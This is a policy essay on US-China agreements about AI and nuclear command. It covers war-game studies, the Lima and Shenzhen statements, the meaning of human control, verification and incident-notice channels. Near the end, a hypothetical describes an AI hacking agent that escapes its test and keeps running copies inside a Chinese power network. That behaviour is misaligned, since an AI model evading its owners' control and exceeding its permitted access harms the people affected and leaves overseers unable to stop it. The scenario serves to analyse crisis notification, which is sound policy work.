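One objection to these experiments is that a model faces no real consequences for its decisions. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier research which found that heavily automated war games were more likely to lead to nuclear use, perhaps because the computers did not account for harms that are hard to quantify. Payne similarly suggests that models lack the fear that restrained leaders in the Cuban Missile Crisis. Human players do not face real consequences either, so the objection also applies to war games with people, though people can at least imagine what the decision would mean.

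No government is known to have given a language model the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and Payne accepts that nobody proposes doing so. A simulated launch is therefore weak evidence that a machine would start a nuclear war.

War games with AI models are better evidence about the advice a model might give than about what it would do if it controlled nuclear weapons. RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* points out that an AI with no connection to the launchers could still advise people on escalation. Rivera and colleagues worry that officials could start carrying out a model's proposals with very little thought, which would leave the model in charge in practice. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a similar worry about planners who depend on brittle recommendations they cannot examine.

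Inconsistent advice could also influence a decision even if no one trusts the machine too much. When Jensen and colleagues repeated crisis prompts five times, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 24 percent of them. A staff officer who already wanted to threaten nuclear use could keep asking until the model recommended it, then cite that answer to his commander as support.

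The influence could also be calming. Gemini 3.1 Pro advised no escalation in 58 percent of its crisis answers, and seeing that option first might help an angry staff. But it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, at 1.9 percent, even though it was the most consistent of the eight, so consistency doesn't guarantee restraint.

The military versions of these models may behave differently, because their owners can add instructions, classified documents and limits on what the model may discuss. Jensen and colleagues say that their findings hold only for the versions they tested, and that any configured system needs its own test. Pete Hegseth's 30-day rule for new models leaves little time for such tests. Results may also depend on language, and a PLA staff would presumably work in Chinese. Jensen and colleagues asked everything in English, but they cite a study by Touchent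 in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

The experiments therefore give good reason to distrust a model's advice on escalation until someone has tested that model for that specific job. It is hard to predict from them whether AI would make a US-China crisis more or less violent, because none of them measured how military officers change their minds after reading a model's recommendation.

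### A better test

A more useful experiment would test serving American and Chinese officials with the advisory tools that their own militaries use. Each team of officials would read about the same crisis, such as a collision during a Chinese exercise near Taiwan, and write down its recommendation. Teams should be free to propose anything, including waiting or telephoning the other side. Some teams would then consult the tool, others would get the same advice from a person, and the rest would only get more time to think. The researchers could see how many teams changed their recommendations, and whether it mattered that the advice came from a machine. They could also plant errors in some of the advice to see who noticed.

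This would need far more people than most war games. Suppose 20 percent of staffs would recommend force without the tool and 40 percent would with it. The researchers would need about 80 staffs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. With three groups and four people in each staff, they would need about 960 officials per country. Testing officials one at a time would cut the number to about 240 but would miss the arguments within a staff that might catch a mistake.

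Neither military would want the other to see its software or learn how its officers respond to it. Each could run the experiment separately, using an agreed scenario, and share only the totals, although either could falsify its figures. A first version with retired officers and commercial models would be much easier to arrange, and Michael Swaine's crisis simulations have already brought American and Chinese participants together. This version would test the officers' judgement fairly well, but the commercial models would only be a stand-in for whatever software the two militaries use.

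## What have the two governments agreed about AI and nuclear weapons, and does it restrain them?

The only thing the American and Chinese governments have publicly agreed about AI and nuclear weapons is that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made that commitment in November 2024. Donald Trump's officials have since announced a broader dialogue on AI, a channel for reporting incidents and an understanding about military operations. None of these is a treaty, and the two governments often describe the same meeting differently.

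| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Officials in Geneva, May 2024 | Raised the misuse of AI, including by China | Objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI |
| Biden and Xi in Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Trump and Xi in Washington, September 2026 | An "SI" dialogue and a channel for "SI incidents" | More dialogue on "AI", an incident channel, and AI under human control |
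| Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, November 2026 | No major military operation without a person involved | Xi asked for AI to stay under human control and did not mention military operations |

### From Geneva to Lima

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their officials would discuss AI. The officials met only once while Biden was in office, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and issued no joint statement. The Chinese side complained about American technology controls and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI.

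Earlier that month, a State Department official had publicly urged China and Russia to promise that only people, never AI, would decide to use nuclear weapons. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) argues that this never appealed to Beijing because China would have been accepting an American demand and getting nothing new in return. The United States had already made the promise by itself in 2022, and had made a similar one with Britain and France.

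Xi accepted the idea six months later anyway, when he met Biden in Lima. The White House reported that both men affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan (2026), *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). China's foreign ministry included the same commitment in its own account. The commitment covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not the warning data behind that decision, the software that finds targets or an order to put forces on alert.

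The promise probably restrained neither government in 2024, because there is no public evidence that either planned to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. It could matter more later if a Chinese leader feared that an American strike would kill him before he could retaliate. He might be tempted by an automatic system, as Soviet leaders were, but his advisers could point out that China had promised not to build one.

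A new president can easily ignore an agreement recorded only in two governments' summaries of a meeting. In May 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) was still urging Trump to reaffirm the agreement. It also wanted experts from both sides to work out what the promise meant in practice, which the two presidents had not done in Lima.

### A dialogue with two names

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new government dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. The talks began in September as part of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary,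 met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Lonergan writes that American officials proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security.

Trump and Xi endorsed the idea in Washington later that month. The White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", whose next exchange would take place by November. Both governments announced the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and promised faster work on the military crisis memorandum. But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a notice would contain.

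The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese account still used "AI". This could cause a misunderstanding, because most people use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than humans, while the Trump administration also uses it for ordinary software. A Chinese official who took "SI incidents" literally might not expect a call about a faulty drone.

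Putting AI into the trade talks has some advantages, because Bessent and He meet often and can reach their presidents quickly. But neither commands military forces, and a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt the talks.

The dialogue probably did not meet in November as promised. In a speech reported on 11 November in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said that the United States had established the dialogue and that "we also expect to exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release. By early December neither government had publicly reported a November session. Officials may have met quietly, but The Straits Times reported that China's commerce ministry announced a video meeting of the new Board of Trade on 13 November, so the ministry was willing to publicise such contact.

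The "U.S.-China Political Dialogue" held in Beijing on 12 November was a separate event. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026) lists party figures, business people and academics among the attendees. An official could claim that the November deadline had been met by pointing to the presidents' conversation about AI a week later. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, which The Korea Times described on 3 December as days away.

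### What the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent made the strongest claims about the 19 November meeting. The next day he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that he called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip.

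The Chinese government published something much less specific. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's own remark and reports no reply from Trump on the subject, no agreement and nothing about military operations.

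Both accounts can be accurate. Xi may have made a general remark, Trump may have agreed with it, and Bessent may have applied it to war when describing it on television. Or the presidents may have discussed military AI in detail and China may have chosen not to publish that. Trump's own description was vaguer than Bessent's. He said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). On the same day, he rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

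The Chinese government has never published the promise, so a Chinese officer could not reasonably be held to it. An American officer could not be either, because Bessent runs the Treasury and cannot give orders to the armed forces. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work, who would monitor it or what counts as a major operation. Until the Pentagon and the PLA turn it into written instructions, it is safest to treat it as an American official's description of a conversation.

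### A declaration on nuclear war

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the same day, and the three issued a short declaration. Most of it concerns reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. At the end they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI or repeat the promise made in Lima.

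The three governments published nearly identical versions of the declaration. The versions differ mainly in the order of the names, according to Ozimek (2026) in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*. China comes first in Beijing's version and the United States in Washington's. The White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) also calls Xi "State Chairman" where the Chinese text has "President".

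Ronald Reagan used the line about nuclear war in 1984, and he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev adopted it together in Geneva in November 1985. The leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France issued it again in January 2022. Less than two months later, Putin invaded Ukraine and put his nuclear forces on higher alert, while China continued to add warheads. Reagan and Gorbachev achieved more, but they also had negotiators working on specific missiles, and in 1987 they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of them.

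The Shenzhen declaration is not backed by such negotiations, gives no timetable for the promised dialogue and proposes no limits on weapons. China has long refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association in Washington, welcomed the line on nuclear war but told reporters, "We need much more than rhetoric." China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, promised that officials would stay in touch. Those officials could discuss AI in warning systems, since a dialogue on "nuclear risks" is broad enough to include it.

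### Summits and votes

The two governments have also been inconsistent in larger forums. In 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China both endorsed the general call to action from the first summit, in The Hague that February. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States and about 60 other states endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 states attending signed the resulting document, but neither the United States nor China did.

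The American government also wrote its own political declaration on military AI in 2023, which more than 50 states joined. China did not join that either.

The United States and China both voted for a general UN resolution on military AI in December 2024. A year later the General Assembly passed a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. More than 110 states supported it, but the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, and China abstained.

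The American government promised in 2022 to keep nuclear weapons under human control, so the votes should not be read as American opposition to that principle. Nuclear powers often vote against resolutions through which other states try to supervise their arsenals. But the votes show that Washington and Beijing prefer to keep this subject to themselves and to decide what their promises mean. China used to be the more reluctant of the two, but since 2025 the American government has pulled back as well.

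Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute, said in Beijing that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic in the current political climate, the South China Morning Post reported. He thought most states still agreed on some basic principles, including human control over the use of force. But states can agree on a principle and still disagree about nearly every case it covers.

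### Ten seconds to approve

Suppose a staff officer is working through a list of suspected missile launchers during a battle. His software shows him a photograph, a location and the label "launcher, 92 percent". He has ten seconds to approve or reject an attack, and he approves it.

The officer's decision meets Bessent's standard, because a human was involved. It is much harder to say whether it was under human control, the phrase Xi used. American policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and American officials tend to avoid the term "meaningful human control". Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that Chinese experts have begun to define that term more concretely, but that the two countries have not agreed on a glossary.

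Unofficial talks have tried to deal with this. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have brought together experts from both countries, who decided to write two glossaries instead of a shared one. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the aim was for each side to understand exactly what the other meant. Translation is also a problem. In Xinhua's English account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi warns about the "safety risks" of AI, while Rediff (2026), an Indian news site, quotes him on "security risks". The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either, but an American official would refer a safety problem to engineers and a security problem to the military or intelligence agencies.

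Ten seconds can be long enough if the officer has spent the previous hour studying that road and knows that no civilian trucks use it, because he might only need to check that the photograph matches. Time is also a poor measure for defence against a missile that will hit a ship in 20 seconds. CNAS (2022) pointed out that shipboard defence systems, unlike nuclear command, do not need a human decision before they respond. Scholars in both countries have wondered whether whole battles could become too fast for people. The Americans call this "hyperwar" and the Chinese call it a battlefield "singularity", according to CNAS (2021).

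A better standard would be based on what the officer can do in his ten seconds. He needs some evidence besides the software's label, or he has no basis for disagreeing with it. He also has to be able to reject an attack without ruining his career. And the system should hold fire if he does nothing, so that a distracted officer doesn't approve an attack by default.

Armed forces could measure in training whether an officer is exercising control over a machine's targeting decisions. Instructors could slip 50 false targets into a list of 1,000. An officer who rejects 45 of them, and few of the real ones, is exercising control, while one who rejects only five is mostly adding ten seconds to the machine's decision. Instructors would also have to count the real targets an officer wrongly rejects, because an officer who rejected everything would catch all 50 false ones.

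Bessent's other phrase, about launching a "major military operation", would require even less. A general could order an air campaign and then let software choose 1,000 targets by itself. Because a person had launched the operation, both governments could say they had kept to the understanding.

### Why nobody could check

Under the expired New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could visit a missile base and count the warheads on a missile. An inspector checking human control would have to find out how officers use a program, and whether they would use it the same way in a war. The requirement for human approval may be a single setting in the software. Either China or the United States could show the other's inspectors a control room where two officers confirm every attack, while another unit ran the same program with that setting off.

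An attack would leave little evidence of whether a person or a program chose the target, since the crater would look the same either way. Reaction times could give a hint, because a battery that always fires half a second after detecting an aircraft is firing too quickly for a person to have approved each shot. But a government could hide this by having the software wait ten seconds before approving its own recommendation.

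Each side could keep records of who approved what and show some of them to the other after an incident. The records would have to be hard to alter, and engineers know how to make them so. But the records would reveal which sensors had found the target and how quickly, and neither military would readily give that information to its most likely enemy.

Outsiders have a slightly better chance of learning about an American breach than a Chinese one, because Congress can question officials and people inside the Pentagon sometimes talk to reporters. China has no independent legislature or press. American officials may therefore suspect that only their side would be held to the promise, although much of what matters in nuclear command is so secret that even Congress might not find out about a breach.

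As long as China keeps most of its warheads in storage, no software could launch most of its force, however it was configured. If China keeps more warheads on its silo missiles, this protection will weaken, and the rest of the world will have to rely more on the Lima statement.

### The case for modest steps

Lonergan suggests judging the September arrangements as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They have no enforcement or verification, and they would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance between the two. They might still reduce secrecy and give the two governments a way to explain themselves, which could make accidental or inadvertent escalation less likely. Bessent gave a similar reason in September, saying that more transparency between the two leading AI powers was very important.

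Both governments have some reason to want this. Lonergan quotes a 2021 Chinese position paper that warned of "strategic miscalculation" caused by military AI. She adds that Chinese leaders see AI as a danger to the Communist Party's hold on power, a concern Washington doesn't share. The two sides could therefore agree that AI is risky but want to talk about different risks.

Several proposals try to keep the agenda small. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. They argue that US-China talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something useful from them. That is broadly right, but China has suspended the maritime talks before, so it could also suspend a similar AI dialogue during the kind of crisis the dialogue was designed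 for. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes that technical experts from government agencies share information on assessing AI models, without negotiating. It would leave red lines for later, when the two sides trust each other more.

An article published by Tsinghua CISS proposes that the two governments start with the misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists, especially for cyberattacks and biological weapons. This is the easiest place to begin because neither government has to admit anything about its own forces, but for the same reason it would do little about the dangers described here. CNAS proposes going further and including conventional weapons, so that each military could learn to tell an accident involving the other's AI from a deliberate attack.

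Other experts would rather settle red lines early. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua scholar and a member of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, argues that the two countries should define security red lines and recognise each other's. She also supports ranking the risks of military AI from most to least serious, an idea from Melanie Sisson of Brookings, who wrote the American part of the same piece.

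Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* pairs an American and a Chinese view of which uses of AI the two countries should accept, and makes more specific proposals. Sisson proposes a rule that only people may start an AI-enabled cyberattack on nuclear command systems, and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University proposes a military hotline for AI incidents.

Sisson's rule is sensible, since a planner who wanted to attack those systems would hardly want software to choose the moment. But the victim could not tell from the code whether a person had approved the attack, so it could not tell whether the rule had been broken. The rule would work mainly inside each government. An American military lawyer, for example, could cite the written rule when refusing to clear a cyber tool that could attack such a network by itself.

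Jiang's hotline addresses a gap in the September channel. Trade officials negotiated that channel, but a PLA commander who sees an American drone boat speeding towards his ship needs to hear from another officer within minutes. A separate military line would be faster if the officers at each end had permission to talk. It would create a new problem if the two channels carried different accounts of the same incident.

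### Sending a notice

The two governments have left much unsettled, as an incident that starts in a company would show. Suppose an American firm is testing an AI agent that can break into computer networks. On Monday night the agent escapes from the test and gets into the network of a Chinese power company near a naval base. The firm's engineers notice on Tuesday morning and stop most copies of the agent, but some are still running in China.

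The firm has to tell the American government, but its lawyers may want to wait because it could face lawsuits and investigations. Officials then have to confirm that the agent is American, and someone has to send the notice. The Treasury led the talks, but other departments know more about computer intrusions, and the Pentagon would want to know why a Chinese naval base was about to lose electricity. On the Chinese side, He Lifeng's staff would have to pass the message to cybersecurity officials and the PLA. If each step took three hours, the PLA might not hear about the agent until a day after finding it.

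The two governments also need a rule about when to send a notice. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of an unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, or of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems, if either could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar rule for AI could require a notice whenever a system has escaped its owner's control, might reach the other country's forces or essential networks, and could look like an attack. A much lower threshold would produce too many notices for anyone to read carefully, while a much higher one would exclude cases like that of the power company.

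Chinese officials would then have to decide whether to believe the notice. An attacker might send the same message to delay their response. Suppose they think at first that there is a 20 percent chance that the intrusion is a deliberate attack. They expect the American government to send a notice after 80 percent of real accidents, and to send a false one in 40 percent of deliberate attacks. Once the notice arrives, the chance of an attack is:

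(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8) = about 11 percent

The notice has nearly halved their suspicion, which helps but may not be enough. If the notice also explained how to shut the program down, and an attacker would reveal that only 4 percent of the time, their estimate of the chance of an attack would fall to about 1 percent.

| What Chinese officials know | Chance of a deliberate attack |
|---|---|
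| They have found the intrusion | 20% |
| They have also received a notice | 11% |
| The notice explains how to shut the program down | about 1% |
| They expected a notice and none has come | 43% |
| They have received a notice, but in a crisis when an attack already seemed 60% likely | 43% |

The channel also makes silence more alarming. Once Chinese officials expect a message, its absence more than doubles their suspicion, even if the American government is silent only because the firm hasn't noticed the escape. Governments could reduce this danger by agreeing that a short first notice may be late or wrong.

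The US government could more easily warn China about an American firm's runaway program than about a secret military one, because it loses nothing by explaining how to remove the firm's program. The two governments could practise on cases like this. If they sent each other accurate notices about minor incidents, officials on both sides would have some reason to believe later ones. By early December 2026 there was no public report that either government had sent such a notice.

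### Three objections

Critics can say that these promises are empty because both governments have promised what they already intended to do, in words they can interpret as they like, and neither can check on the other. This is mostly true of the sentence from Lima. But China refused to endorse similar language for some time before Xi agreed to it, which suggests that Chinese officials thought the words meant something. A promise can also help settle arguments inside a government, as the example of the military lawyer shows. There is no public sign yet that this has happened in either country, and the Pentagon issued its "speed wins" strategy after Lima.

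Another worry is that talks favour whichever side is ahead. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials recommended the talks partly because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read this would have good reason to say as little as possible. American critics, in turn, could object that Bessent's offer to exchange testing methods might help Chinese companies catch up. Much depends on what the two sides share. Sharing methods for testing whether a model obeys its instructions probably makes both countries safer, but sharing the test results would let a rival see where to attack.

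The most serious objection to a pledge is that a government can gain by breaking it. If the United States made its officers check every target and China secretly did not, American forces would fight more slowly, and the Chinese government could still have a reputation for restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and it is a strong argument against unverifiable limits on conventional weapons. It is a much weaker argument against the promise on nuclear use, because neither government is likely to want a machine that could start a nuclear war without orders.

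It is also fairly weak against incident notices. If China sent false ones, American officials would soon learn to ignore them and would be roughly where they were before the channel existed. The main risk is that they would believe the first important lie, sent to cover a real attack. Commanders can limit that risk by continuing to protect their forces while they check whether a notice is true, which does little harm if the other side is honest.
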